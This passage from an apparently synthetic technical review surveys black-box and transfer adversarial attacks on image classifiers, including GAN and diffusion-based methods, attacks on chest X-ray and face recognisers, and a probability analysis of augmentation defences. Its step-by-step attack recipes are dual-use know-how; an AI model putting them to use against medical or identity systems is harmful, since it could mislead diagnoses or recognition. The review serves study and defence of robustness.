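DaST needed 20 million queries to train the stand-in. Zhou and colleagues also tested the Boundary Attack, which likewise uses only labels, on the same target model. It fooled the model every time with changes of similar size, using an average of 671 queries per image. An attacker would therefore have to alter about 30,000 images before DaST saved any queries. DaST's advantage is that its queries are all different, while the Boundary Attack submits near-copies that can reveal the attack.

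The method was much less successful on CIFAR-10. When the target returned only labels, the stand-in classified 20.35% of the test photographs correctly, and the same type of attack fooled the target 28.42% of the time. The changes were also much smaller, equivalent to about five grey levels per pixel, so the harder task doesn't fully explain the drop from 98.35%. The rate rose to 59.71% when the target returned probabilities, and to 93.13% when the team also switched to a stand-in from the same family of designs as the target.

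### Twenty images and no queries

The no-query attack of Li and colleagues must use a stand-in model trained on at most 20 images. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images memorises them, and adversarial examples made with it transfer poorly.

They used an autoencoder instead, a network that compresses an image and then redraws it. In their best version, the attacker picks one image from each of two classes as a prototype, and the network has to redraw every image as the prototype of its class. For image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the loss is

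$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big\|\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x_i))-x^{(y_i)}\big\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{Enc}$ compresses, $\mathrm{Dec}$ redraws and $x^{(y_i)}$ is the prototype. The network can't do this without distinguishing the classes, but it overfits less than a classifier. To attack an image, the program changes its pixels so that the redrawn version moves away from the correct prototype and towards images of the other class. It then strengthens the effect on the network's inner layers, which helps the change transfer.

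Li and colleagues tested this on eight ImageNet classifiers, with a limit of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. They reported the accuracy that remained after the attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Stand-in | Average accuracy of the targets after the attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, 20 images | 81.29% |
| Plain autoencoder, 20 images | 57.78% |
| Prototype autoencoder, 20 images | 33.94% |
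| Prototype autoencoder with 20 decoders, 20 images | 31.26% |
| Ordinary classifier, all 1.2 million training images | 36.26% |

The comparison in the last two rows was apparently uneven, because Li and colleagues describe the strengthening step only for the autoencoders. This weakens the apparent evidence that 20 images can be more useful than a million.

The attack on the commercial celebrity recogniser also worked better when the stand-in was trained on more data. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, the attack reduced accuracy to 15.40%, close to the 14.29% achieved with a face recognition network trained on millions of images. At a limit of 0.08, the figures were 33.67% and 21.85%. A larger perturbation can evidently make up for some of a poor stand-in's faults, so the quality of the stand-in matters more when the picture has to look untouched.

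The method is also slow, since the attacker trains a new stand-in for every picture, in up to 15,000 steps.

### Generators that produce the perturbation in one pass

Most attacks on a stand-in model repeat the gradient calculation many times for each picture. A generator can instead learn to produce the perturbation. Training it takes time, but each new picture then needs only one pass through the generator.

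AdvGAN, from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, is an early example. Its generator takes an image $x$ and produces a perturbation $G(x)$, which the program adds to the image. The training objective has three parts:

$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha L_{\text{GAN}}+\beta L_{\text{hinge}}$$

The first part, $L_{\text{adv}}$, is low when the classifier under attack gives $x+G(x)$ the label the attacker wants. The second, $L_{\text{GAN}}$, is the usual GAN loss, with the altered image $x+G(x)$ in place of a wholly generated one. The third, $L_{\text{hinge}}=\mathbb{E}_x[\max(0,\|G(x)\|_2-c)]$, is zero until the overall size of the perturbation exceeds $c$, and then grows with the excess.

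AdvGAN's discriminator compares altered images with real ones from their original class, so an altered X-ray of a healthy chest still looks healthy. Jekyll adds diseases to X-rays, and its discriminator compares each forged X-ray with real cases of the disease, which pushes the generator to make a healthy chest look ill.

An attacker who lacks the target's parameters trains AdvGAN against a stand-in model that learns from the target's outputs. Xiao and colleagues compared two versions of this attack. In the static version, they trained the stand-in on ordinary images and then kept it fixed. In the dynamic version, they alternated between training the generator and updating the stand-in with the target's outputs on the latest altered images.

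The correction raised the success rate on all five classifiers, most of all on the two for CIFAR-10. On those two, with a limit of 8 grey levels, the static version obtained the chosen wrong label 10.3% and 13.3% of the time, and the dynamic version 78.5% and 81.8%. On the three MNIST classifiers, with a limit of 0.3, the static version's rates ranged from 30.7% to 87.3%, and the dynamic version's from 90.1% to 94.0%. A generator trained against a fixed stand-in can exploit faults that the target doesn't share, and querying the target reveals which faults those are.

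For these results, the attacker could query the target throughout the generator's training and had images from the same collection as the target's training set, though not the same images. Once trained, the generator can alter 1,000 images in less than a hundredth of a second. But adversarial training remained a strong defence, as one adversarially trained digit classifier still had 92.76% accuracy under AdvGAN's black-box attack.

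### Paintings, comics and chest X-rays

An attacker who can't query the target might not have images from its domain either. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Naseer, Khan and colleagues tested whether a generator trained on unrelated pictures could fool ImageNet classifiers. They trained it on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 chest X-rays.

The generator can change the picture freely, and the program then clips any pixel change that exceeds the limit. A fixed, pre-trained classifier replaces the discriminator. Its scores are $a$ for the original picture and $a'$ for the altered one, and the generator learns to maximise the cross-entropy of the difference $a'-a$ for the original label. This rewards the generator for lowering the original label's score relative to the others, with each change measured from the score for the original picture.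 In a test with paintings, replacing the ordinary loss with this one raised the success rate against one target from 79.21% to 86.95%. The pictures need no human labels, because the classifier's prediction for the original picture can serve as the label.

In their abstract, Naseer and colleagues report success rates of up to about 99% with perturbations limited to 10 grey levels. The attacker lacked the target's parameters but had another classifier trained on ImageNet. In one test, a generator trained on paintings, with VGG-16 as the stand-in model, changed the answer of the closely related VGG-19 on 98.97% of photographs. The rate was 47.90% against ResNet-152, which has a different design.

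For a stricter test, they replaced the ImageNet stand-in with CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. With the same limit, the shares of ImageNet photographs whose label changed were much smaller:

| Source of the perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
| Generator trained on chest X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
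| Generator trained on paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |

These rates include any change of label, even from one wrong answer to another. Against the last two targets, the generator trained on X-rays did only about four percentage points better than random noise. It changed 88.12% of VGG-19's answers when each pixel could move by up to 32 levels, but random noise with the same limit changed 61.07%. DenseNet-121 was the hardest target to fool even though it has the same design as CheXNet, so a matching design seems to help the attack little if the two networks were trained on very different data.

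The stand-in's training data also mattered more than the pictures used to train the generator. With VGG-16 as the stand-in, a generator trained on paintings worked almost as well against VGG-19 as one trained on ImageNet photographs, which gave 99.44%. For a small perturbation, a public classifier that resembles the target may therefore be more useful than a large collection of public images. In feature insertion, by contrast, the GAN has to learn what a disease looks like from images of it.

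### From ImageNet to other tasks

ImageNet and classifiers trained on it are free to download, so an attacker is more likely to start from them than from a pneumonia detector. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used only ImageNet and its classifiers to attack classifiers for seven other image collections. They made no queries to the target classifiers and changed each pixel by at most 10 grey levels.

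The final layers of an ImageNet classifier sort pictures into ImageNet's own categories, which are useless for telling one aircraft model from another. The middle layers respond to more general features, such as textures and parts of shapes, that other classifiers probably use too. The team therefore trained the generator to disrupt a middle layer $L$ instead of the final answer, by minimising

$$\cos\big(f^L(x'),f^L(x)\big)$$

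where $f^L(x)$ and $f^L(x')$ are the layer's activations for the original and the altered picture.

They also tried two refinements. One randomly varied the images' brightness and contrast during training, to imitate other collections. The other averaged the layer's feature maps to find the parts of the picture that most of them responded to, and concentrated the attack there.

Zhang and colleagues reported that the attack, with VGG-16 as the stand-in and varied brightness and contrast, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.78% to 52.81%. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy fell only from 96.03% to 88.03%.

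The attack did far more damage to classifiers that distinguish bird species, car models or aircraft types. The strongest version, which used the averaged feature maps and DenseNet-169 as the stand-in, cut their average accuracy from 90.85% to 20.75%. These classes differ in finer details, so less disruption may be enough to change the answer. The images are also much larger, at 448 by 448 pixels instead of 32 by 32, so the attack can alter many more pixels. Developers often build such classifiers by starting from an ImageNet network, in which case the target and the attacker's stand-in would have similar middle layers from the outset.

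Later generators also target the internal features of stand-in models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, describes a generator that uses two stand-in networks trained without labels. It disrupts features of overall structure in one network and of local texture in the other.

### Aiming for a particular label

In a targeted attack, the perturbation has to push the image towards one particular label, so disrupting the features is not enough when there are several possible labels.

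In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) found that earlier targeted attacks across datasets had used information from the supposedly unknown dataset. Earlier researchers had trained their generators on other images but calculated the loss with a stand-in classifier trained on the target's dataset. Some had also used that dataset's labels or all its images to learn what the intended class looked like. An attacker targeting a classifier trained on a hospital's private images would have none of this. The criticism applies to the targeted version of Naseer and colleagues' attack, but not to their untargeted test with CheXNet.

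Gonçalves and colleagues proposed an alternative called CD-MTA. Its generator takes two pictures, the one to alter ($x_s$) and an example of the wanted class ($x_t$). During training, it learns to make the altered picture $x_s'$ resemble the example in a middle layer $l$ of the stand-in:

$$L_{\text{feat}}=1-\cos\big(f_l(x_s'),f_l(x_t)\big)$$

A second term does the same for the features that the generator itself extracts. Neither term uses a label, so in principle the attacker can target a class that neither the generator nor the stand-in was trained on, given one picture of it. Keeping the pictures' spatial layout lets the generator place the features of a bird's beak, for example, where they appear in that picture.

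The generator was trained on ImageNet alone and could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels. An attack succeeded if the target model returned the requested label, and the success rates are averaged over all labels. The ranges below cover different stand-in models and, for each of the first three collections, three target models. The second column gives the success rate expected if the classifier's answers were unrelated to the requested label.

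| Target's task (number of labels) | Unrelated answers | Two earlier methods | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (200) | 0.5% | 0.5–1.6% | 5.9–12.8% |
| Car models (196) | 0.5% | 0.2–0.6% | 4.8–18.7% |
| Aircraft types (100) | 1% | 0.6–1.8% | 5.3–21.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 1% | 0.8–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| House numbers (10) | 10% | 2.0–9.9% | 15.7–19.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 10% | 3.6–9.9% | 9.0–13.1% |
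| STL-10 (10) | 10% | 3.9–10.4% | 5.8–6.7% |

Without information from the target's dataset, the earlier methods hardly did better than chance. CD-MTA clearly did better on birds, cars and aircraft, but even at best it succeeded only about one time in five. It was close to chance on CIFAR-10 and below chance on STL-10, another collection of everyday objects.

The earlier methods also tended to produce wrong answers from the classes used in training. Gonçalves and colleagues altered pictures from 800 ImageNet classes that the generators had not trained on. With the earlier methods, about 30% of the wrong answers were among the 200 training classes, compared with about 20% for random noise and for CD-MTA.

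CD-MTA succeeded more often when the target had also been trained on ImageNet. Its success rate was up to 56.90% on the 800 new classes, but it was lower against targets trained with some unusual kinds of augmentation. As in Naseer's experiments, training the stand-in on the target's own data helped the attack greatly.

### Medical targets and shared pre-training

None of these generators was used to attack a medical classifier. Naseer and colleagues came closest, but they used chest X-rays to attack a classifier of everyday photographs. Someone attacking a hospital's classifier would probably have to use everyday photographs to attack a classifier of medical images.

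*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova and colleagues, 2021) studied how well attacks transfer between medical classifiers, using images from ophthalmology, radiology and pathology. Attacks transferred considerably less well when the stand-in and the target were trained on different data, and even less well when their network designs also differed. Pre-training both on ImageNet could greatly increase transfer, even between different designs.

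Private training data therefore give a hospital some protection, but it may lose part of that protection if it builds its classifier on a popular public network. Such networks are attractive because medical collections are often small. The increase in transfer was largest where pre-training had improved the classifiers most, so avoiding pre-training could reduce accuracy. Shared pre-training also complicates the test with CheXNet, which started from ImageNet weights and so was not entirely unrelated to its targets.

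*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) exploits shared pre-training by attacking classifiers built on a pre-trained encoder, a network that turns pictures into general-purpose features. The attacker's pictures come from a different dataset than the classifier's. In one set of results on CIFAR-10, accuracy after the attack was 10.21% for each of ten encoders. The identical figures suggest that the classifiers gave nearly every picture the same label. If a hospital used a public encoder, an attacker could download that part of its system and would only have to guess the rest.

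Researchers are also extending transfer attacks to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) includes a targeted test on small chest X-rays, with changes limited to 16 grey levels. It treats X-rays as a harder case than ordinary photographs because they contain fewer distinct objects, have different textures and look less like pictures on the web. A stand-in model trained mostly on web pictures is therefore less likely to share the features that the target uses to read an X-ray.

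## Steering a ready-made image generator towards a wrong answer

In an unrestricted attack, which has no limit on pixel changes, the attacker can alter the hair or expression of a face, the weather in a photograph or the signs of disease in an X-ray. Jekyll makes large changes by adding diseases to X-rays, but the attacker has to train a new generator for each disease. An attacker can instead take someone else's trained generator, leave its weights unchanged, and search for an input that produces an image that misleads the classifier.

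This freedom makes success harder to define, because the original label may no longer fit the altered picture. Someone has to decide which label is now correct, and the reported success rate depends on that decision.

### The latent vector of a face

A generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. In a well-trained generator, nearby vectors usually give similar images, so moving in small steps from one vector to another gradually turns one face into another, and the faces in between still look natural.

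Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, used StyleGAN2, a GAN that can generate realistic faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels. StyleGAN2 converts its random input into 512 numbers, which control all 18 of its layers. Early layers mostly affect pose and face shape, and later ones mostly colour and fine texture. Na and colleagues instead gave each layer its own 512 numbers, so their latent vector has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers, compared with about 3.1 million colour values in the finished picture.

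To alter a real photograph, the attacker first needs a latent vector from which the generator can reproduce it. A second ready-made network, the encoder, estimates this vector. The generator's version of the face is never an exact copy, so the team used only photographs for which the target model gave the same answer on the original and the generated version.

### A search that uses only the top label

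Suppose the attacker has a photograph of Alice and wants the target model to answer "Bob". The encoder provides a vector $w_A$ for Alice and a vector $w_B$ for a photograph of Bob. The attack, called Latent-HSJA, looks for

$$\min_w \|w-w_A\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad F(G(w))=\text{Bob}$$

where $G$ is the generator and $F$ is the target model. In other words, it looks for the vector closest to Alice's that still gets the answer "Bob". The search starts at $w_B$ and needs only the top label:

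1. Try the point halfway between the current vector and $w_A$. If the answer is still "Bob", continue towards Alice, and otherwise go back towards Bob. Keep halving the interval until it closes in on the boundary where the answer changes.
2. Make $N$ small random shifts $u_k$ from that boundary point, generate a face for each and submit it. Set $\varphi_k$ to 1 if the answer is "Bob" and to −1 if it isn't, then compute the average $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \varphi_k u_k$. This average points roughly straight into the region where the answer is "Bob".
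3. Take a step in that direction, shortening it if necessary to keep the answer "Bob".
4. Return to step 1 from the new point.

After step 3, the next line towards Alice usually meets the boundary closer to her vector. Progress stops when the line meets the boundary at a right angle. Na and colleagues took the procedure from HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), an earlier method that searches over pixels. Their main change was to run it on latent vectors.

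### The 307 identities and a commercial service

For their main test, the team trained a face classifier on 4,263 photographs of 307 people from CelebA-HQ, a public collection of celebrity pictures. The classifier correctly identified 87.82% of other photographs. The team then ran the attack on 100 randomly chosen photographs.

The success rate was 100% by construction, because the search never accepts a face that gets any answer but "Bob". What matters is how much the result looks like Alice. The team measured this with a score from a face recognition network, on which higher means more similar, and compared it with the original HSJA:

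| Queries | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA (pixels) | 0.538 | 0.569 | 0.728 | 0.821 | 0.895 |
| Latent-HSJA | 0.665 | 0.719 | 0.797 | 0.811 | 0.819 |

The latent search was better up to 5,000 queries, when the pixel search still produced visibly noisy pictures. After that, the latent search hardly improved and the pixel search overtook it. The comparison also favours the latent search, because its score measures similarity to the generator's version of Alice rather than to her photograph, and so ignores any detail the encoder lost.

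With the company's permission, Na and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's celebrity recognition service, which covers more than 10,000 people. They ran the attack on five random pairs of celebrities, using about 20,000 queries for each. At Clarifai's price of $0.001 per query, each picture cost about $20. The average similarity was 0.694, which the attack on their own classifier reached with fewer than 1,000 queries. The service was evidently harder to attack, but five runs are too few to show how much harder.

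An attacker may not need a photograph of Bob. The team submitted random faces from an older StyleGAN, trained on a different collection, to their own classifier. The classifier assigned 183 of its 307 names to the first 1,000 faces, and 305 to 80,000 faces. Any of these faces could serve as a starting point.

A later test suggests that an attack designed to always end on a misclassified picture can still fail. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted Latent-HSJA to a different generator and used it against a classifier of everyday photographs. The classifier still gave the correct answer for 37.9% of the pictures after 360 queries, and for 45.2% after 7,200. The search ends right on the boundary between the correct label and a wrong one, so the rounding of colours in an ordinary 8-bit image file pushed many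 pictures back to their original label. An attacker could probably avoid this by rounding each picture before submitting it.

It is harder to establish whose face the final picture shows. Na and colleagues assumed that faces with close vectors look alike to people, but found that this sometimes fails. They relied on automatic similarity scores and had no people check the results. If a viewer would see a stranger who resembles both Alice and Bob, the label "Bob" is less clearly wrong. The team also attacked a gender classifier by searching from a man's face towards a woman's, or the reverse, and the invented faces in between have no correct label to look up.

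Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the original photograph $x_0$ and adding only the difference between two generated pictures:

$$x = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s)$$

Here $z_s$ is the latent vector of the original and $z$ is the altered one. The encoder's errors appear in both generated pictures and largely cancel out. In one test on ImageNet photographs, where any wrong answer counted as a success, the altered pictures scored 0.996 after 5,000 queries on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. HSJA scored 0.860. The change is so slight that the original label almost certainly still applies, but this also leaves the attack little freedom to change what the picture shows. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, the score was only 0.906.

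### Faces that a classifier labels as aeroplanes

Another way to avoid the problem is to use a picture with no correct label. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object has to choose one of them even when it receives a cartoon face. Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, searched for faces that would get a particular label, such as "aeroplane".

They attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for 43 kinds of German traffic sign, using StyleGANs trained on human or cartoon faces. For a wanted label $t$, the search looks for

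$$z'=\arg\min_z \ell_{CE}\big(F(G(z)),t\big)$$

The loss $\ell_{CE}$ is low when the classifier gives $t$ a high probability. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can follow the gradient of this loss. Hu and Pang worked without the parameters, so they used the classifier's output scores and Powell's method, which searches along one direction at a time for the vector with the lowest loss. They allowed up to 25,000 queries per picture.

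With the parameters, the average success rate was between 97.44% and 100%, depending on the classifier and the GAN. Without them, it was 83% to 97% on CIFAR-10 and 62.09% to 91.86% on traffic signs. An attack counted as successful if the classifier ranked the wanted label first, however low its probability, so these rates don't show that the classifiers were confident in their mistakes. The rates are also averages, and in the weakest cases the attack without parameters obtained some sign labels every time and others only once in ten attempts.

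Hu and Pang also used HSJA to make small changes to real face photographs, limited to 8 grey levels. The classifier then gave the target traffic sign 25.35% of the time, compared with 91.86% for faces from the GAN. On CIFAR-10, HSJA did slightly better than the GAN, at 97.78% against 90%. An attacker using the GAN has an advantage because they can use any face, while the perturbation has to work on a given photograph.

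The method needs no images like those the classifier handles, which is unusual for an attack without a stand-in model. But anyone who looks at the input will notice a face where a traffic sign should be, so the method suits only systems that nobody watches. Developers can also add a detector that rejects pictures unlike the training data. Against three such detectors, the attack's success rate without access to the parameters ranged from 0.23% to 75%. A detector's performance could also vary widely between tasks. One called ATOM let through at most 2.56% of the attacks on traffic signs but up to 34% of those on CIFAR-10.

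### X-rays drawn from altered reports

Some generators take a written description as input, so an attacker can change the picture by changing the words. In *CoRPA*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) did this with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. They fine-tuned it on MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection of chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them.

The classifiers had to choose among six labels: healthy, cancer, enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia and collapsed lung. A radiologist listed phrases that indicate each one, which the team grouped into 17 clinical concepts, such as "nodule" or "infection". The attack on each X-ray had four steps:

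1. A program reads the report and records which of the 17 concepts are present.
2. It changes this record at random, either by altering the signs of the same disease or by adding signs of a second one.
3. It rewrites the report to match, deleting sentences or inserting sentences from other reports.
4. Stable Diffusion draws a new X-ray from the rewritten report.

The team made four new images for each of 3,590 test X-rays, 14,360 in all, and gave them to seven classifiers. They counted 80.1% of the results as successful attacks. The rate was 47.3% when only the signs of the same disease changed and 88.2% when a second disease was added to the report.

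The correct label came from the altered report. If only the signs of the same disease changed, the original label still applied. If the report gained a second disease, the classifier had to rank the original label and the new one as its top two. This second rule is demanding, since six labels form 15 pairs and a classifier that ranked them at random would fail 93% of the time. The classifiers had also learned to choose one label per image. A rate of 88.2% is therefore a poor measure of how misleading the pictures were.

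The rule makes even less sense for healthy patients, whose X-rays were the source of more than half of the images with an added disease. When pneumonia was added to a healthy chest X-ray, the classifier was counted as correct only if its top two labels were "healthy" and "pneumonia". If it ranked pneumonia first and fluid second, the attack counted as a success, although no radiologist would call a chest with pneumonia healthy.

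The 47.3% is easier to interpret, but it has no baseline. Rafferty and colleagues did not test X-rays generated from unaltered reports, and they report no radiologist's reading of the X-rays generated from altered ones. The classifiers' average AUC fell from between 0.653 and 0.848 on real X-rays to between 0.524 and 0.547 on the generated ones, which is close to guessing. The altered concepts may have confused the classifiers, but Stable Diffusion may also have failed to draw the diseases properly.

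The team concluded that classifiers that resist ordinary attacks can be less robust to this one. The evidence is weak, because the attack's overall success rate varied only from 76.1% to 82.2% across the seven classifiers.

CoRPA is also closer to a stress test than to a practical attack. It makes random changes instead of targeting a particular classifier's weaknesses, and it generates a new chest X-ray rather than editing the patient's own.

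### What diffusion models change for the attacker

According to *ScoreAdv* (2025), early attacks that modified GAN latent codes produced images of limited quality, and more recent unrestricted attacks use diffusion models. Na and colleagues needed a GAN that specialised in faces, whereas a general diffusion model can redraw almost any photograph. Because a diffusion model removes noise in many small steps, an attacker can also intervene during the process as well as before it.

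Chen and colleagues use Stable Diffusion to make pictures that a classifier mislabels. They turn a photograph partly into noise, then use Stable Diffusion to remove the noise in five steps. Before the first step and after each one, they submit candidate pictures to the target classifier and use its scores to push the latent vector towards the most likely wrong label. With up to 720 queries per picture, the attack lowered the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%. The best competing attack, which relied on stand-in models, lowered it to 17.7%.

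A stronger version also gives the diffusion model the name of the most likely wrong label as an instruction. Accuracy fell to 6.1%, but Chen and colleagues warn that the picture can take on features of the other class. If a dog starts to look like a wolf, the answer "wolf" may be partly right. They measured image quality with a statistic that compares whole collections of pictures, so it can't show whether a particular picture of a dog still shows a dog.

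An attacker can now also search through edits described in plain language. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) uses Gemma 4, a language model that accepts images, to propose three edits to a photograph: one to the background, one to the weather or atmosphere, and one to the material or colour. FLUX.2, an image editor that follows written instructions, makes these edits. The program then submits each edited image to the classifier and subtracts the score for the correct label from the highest score for a wrong one. Gemma refines the most successful edit, and the program combines edits whenever the combination increases this difference.

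The attack fooled eight ImageNet classifiers between 77.90% and 97.69% of the time, with a limit of 100 queries per picture. Successful attacks needed about 6 to 14 queries on average. The attacker does not have to train a model, and each picture takes about 26 seconds on a powerful graphics card.

The pictures also transfer to other classifiers, which helps an attacker who can't query the target. Those made against one classifier, Swin, fooled ten others 36.7% to 62.3% of the time. An attacker can also use images from a diffusion model to train a stand-in model. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with a diffusion service in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* and report attack success of 98.68%, though their method still needs some queries.

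Song and colleagues took several precautions to keep the original label correct. They instructed Gemma not to replace the object or name another class. If an instruction mentioned another ImageNet category and the classifier predicted that category, they counted the attack as a failure. Gemma also compared the pictures before and after each apparent success and rejected the new one if the main object had changed. This check is stricter than a similarity score, but the same model proposed and judged the edits. If Gemma misses a change to the object, a correct answer from the classifier can count as a successful attack.

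### A clinician's reading

Asking a clinician is the most direct way to find out whether the meaning of a medical image has changed, and *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* describes such a check. The paper's attack inserts an invented word into a short description of a chest X-ray and adjusts how Stable Diffusion interprets that word until the redrawn image misleads the classifier. It is a white-box attack because it uses the classifier's gradients.

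One classifier detected only atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Its AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.39 under the attack, while a clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images. So in nearly all of these cases, the original label was probably still right and the classifier was wrong.

When the classifiers looked for 15 diseases at once, the clinician's reading stayed the same for only 73.8% of the altered images. In the other 26.2%, the redrawn X-ray may have shown something different, so the classifier's new answer may not have been a mistake. Some of the clinician's readings may also have changed because a clinician can read the same X-ray differently on two occasions. A second reading of unaltered images would show how often that happens. Without it, up to about a quarter of the apparent successes in this test are uncertain.

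## Label-independent data augmentation

If a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as a printed marker in the corner of an X-ray, an attacker may fool it by adding that feature to a healthy person's scan. A developer can defend against this by adding the feature to training images at random, regardless of their labels, so that it no longer predicts the disease.

The approach has no standard name, and researchers do not appear to have tested it against GAN-generated features. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski, 2023) describes the closest published scheme, which randomly pastes objects such as rulers into pictures of skin. Simple probability is enough to work out much of what such a scheme can and can't do.

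### How random insertion changes the odds

In a hypothetical hospital dataset, half the scans come from cancer patients and half from healthy people. A faint background texture appears in 90% of the cancer scans and 10% of the healthy ones, perhaps because the sickest patients go to a different scanner. A visible lesion appears in five in six cancer scans and one in six healthy ones. Within each group, the texture and the lesion occur independently.

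Let $T$ stand for whether the texture is present and $L$ for whether a lesion is. The odds of cancer are then

$$\frac{P(\text{cancer}\mid T,L)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid T,L)}=\frac{P(T\mid\text{cancer})}{P(T\mid\text{healthy})}\times\frac{P(L\mid\text{cancer})}{P(L\mid\text{healthy})}$$

The texture multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and its absence multiplies them by 1/9. A lesion multiplies them by 5, and its absence by 0.2. Suppose the classifier has learned these multipliers exactly. A healthy scan with neither feature has odds of 0.2 × 1/9 = 0.022, or a 2% probability. If an attacker inserts the texture, the odds rise to 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and the probability to 64%, although the scan still shows no lesion.

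Now suppose the developer adds the texture to a random share $q$ of all training scans. Scans that already have it stay as they are. The factor for the texture's presence becomes

$$\frac{q+(1-q)\times 0.9}{q+(1-q)\times 0.1}$$

When $q$ is one half, this is 0.95/0.55 = 1.73 instead of 9, so the same attack produces odds of only 0.35, or a probability of 26%.

An attacker can also erase the texture from a cancer patient's scan, and random insertion does nothing to stop that. It reduces the number of texture-free scans by the same proportion in both groups, so the factor for the texture's absence is

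$$\frac{(1-q)\times 0.1}{(1-q)\times 0.9}=\frac{1}{9}$$

The share $q$ cancels out, so a cancer scan with a lesion but no texture has odds of 5 × 1/9 = 0.56, or a probability of 36%, with or without the augmentation.

To close this gap, the developer has to control the texture in every training scan. A program flips a coin for each scan to decide whether it should have the texture, then adds or removes the texture if needed. Half the scans in each group then have the texture, so both factors equal 1 and only the lesion affects the answer.

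| Training scans | Healthy scan, no lesion: untouched → texture inserted | Cancer scan with lesion: untouched → texture erased | Accuracy on untouched scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 2% → 64% | 98% → 36% | 90% |
| Texture added to a random half | 2% → 26% | 90% → 36% | 87% |
| Texture set by coin flip | 17% → 17% | 83% → 83% | 83% |

The two middle columns show the probability of cancer, and the accuracy assumes that the classifier predicts cancer when this probability is above 50%. Without augmentation, the classifier in effect relies only on the texture, because a factor of 9 always outweighs a factor of 5. This gives the best accuracy at this hospital. At another hospital, where the texture is unrelated to cancer, it would be right only half the time, while the classifier trained with coin flips would still be right 83% of the time. The defence therefore appears to reduce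 accuracy in an ordinary test on scans from the same source.

The coin flip works fully only if the altered scans replace the originals. Augmentation usually keeps the originals too. The texture would then appear in 70% of all cancer scans and 30% of all healthy ones, so its presence would still multiply the odds of cancer by 2.3.

The inserted texture also has to look like the real one. If the network can distinguish them, it can learn that the real texture predicts cancer and the artificial one does not. The defence would then fail against an attacker whose GAN generates a more convincing texture than the developer's program does.

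### Frames, rulers and glasses

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues used random insertion without removal. One of their tasks was to separate benign from malignant skin lesions in close-up photographs, some of which have a black frame or dark corners. In a sample of about 4,000 photographs, the team found frames in 26% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones.

During training, the team added a frame to each image with probability $p$, using six designs that were randomly rotated and scaled. To measure how much the classifier relied on frames, they inserted frames of five other designs into every test image and counted how many predictions changed. They did the same with rulers copied from other photographs. The table gives the results for $p=0.5$. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

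| Feature and network | Answers that changed after insertion: ordinary training → augmented | F1 on untouched images: ordinary training → augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Frame, DenseNet-121 | 25.6% → 0.7% | 88.2% → 88.2% |
| Frame, EfficientNet-B2 | 6.7% → 4.1% | 86.6% → 79.1% |
| Frame, vision transformer | 66.6% → 2.1% | 88.9% → 90.2% |
| Ruler, DenseNet-121 | 1.9% → 1.2% | 89.6% → 88.9% |
| Ruler, EfficientNet-B2 | 2.3% → 2.1% | 87.9% → 89.0% |
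| Ruler, vision transformer | 2.5% → 0.5% | 88.9% → 80.3% |

Before augmentation, pasting a frame onto images changed two thirds of the vision transformer's predictions, always from benign to malignant. The network had one of the highest F1 scores on unmodified images, so the ordinary test did not reveal the problem.

A frame initially multiplies the odds of malignancy by about 5. Adding frames to a random half of the images lowers this factor to about 1.2, which fits the large improvement for frames. The defence does not also remove frames, but this matters little because most malignant images have no frame anyway. The absence of a frame multiplies the odds by only 0.78, so an attacker gains little by erasing one. Insertion alone may therefore be enough for features that are rare in both malignant and benign images, which is useful because pasting an object is much easier than removing it.

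EfficientNet lost more than 7 points of F1 when trained with frames, and the vision transformer lost more than 8 when trained with rulers, so the increase in errors was not always negligible, although Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues describe it that way. Their largest reported improvement, more than fiftyfold, depends on choosing the best $p$ for each network after seeing the results.

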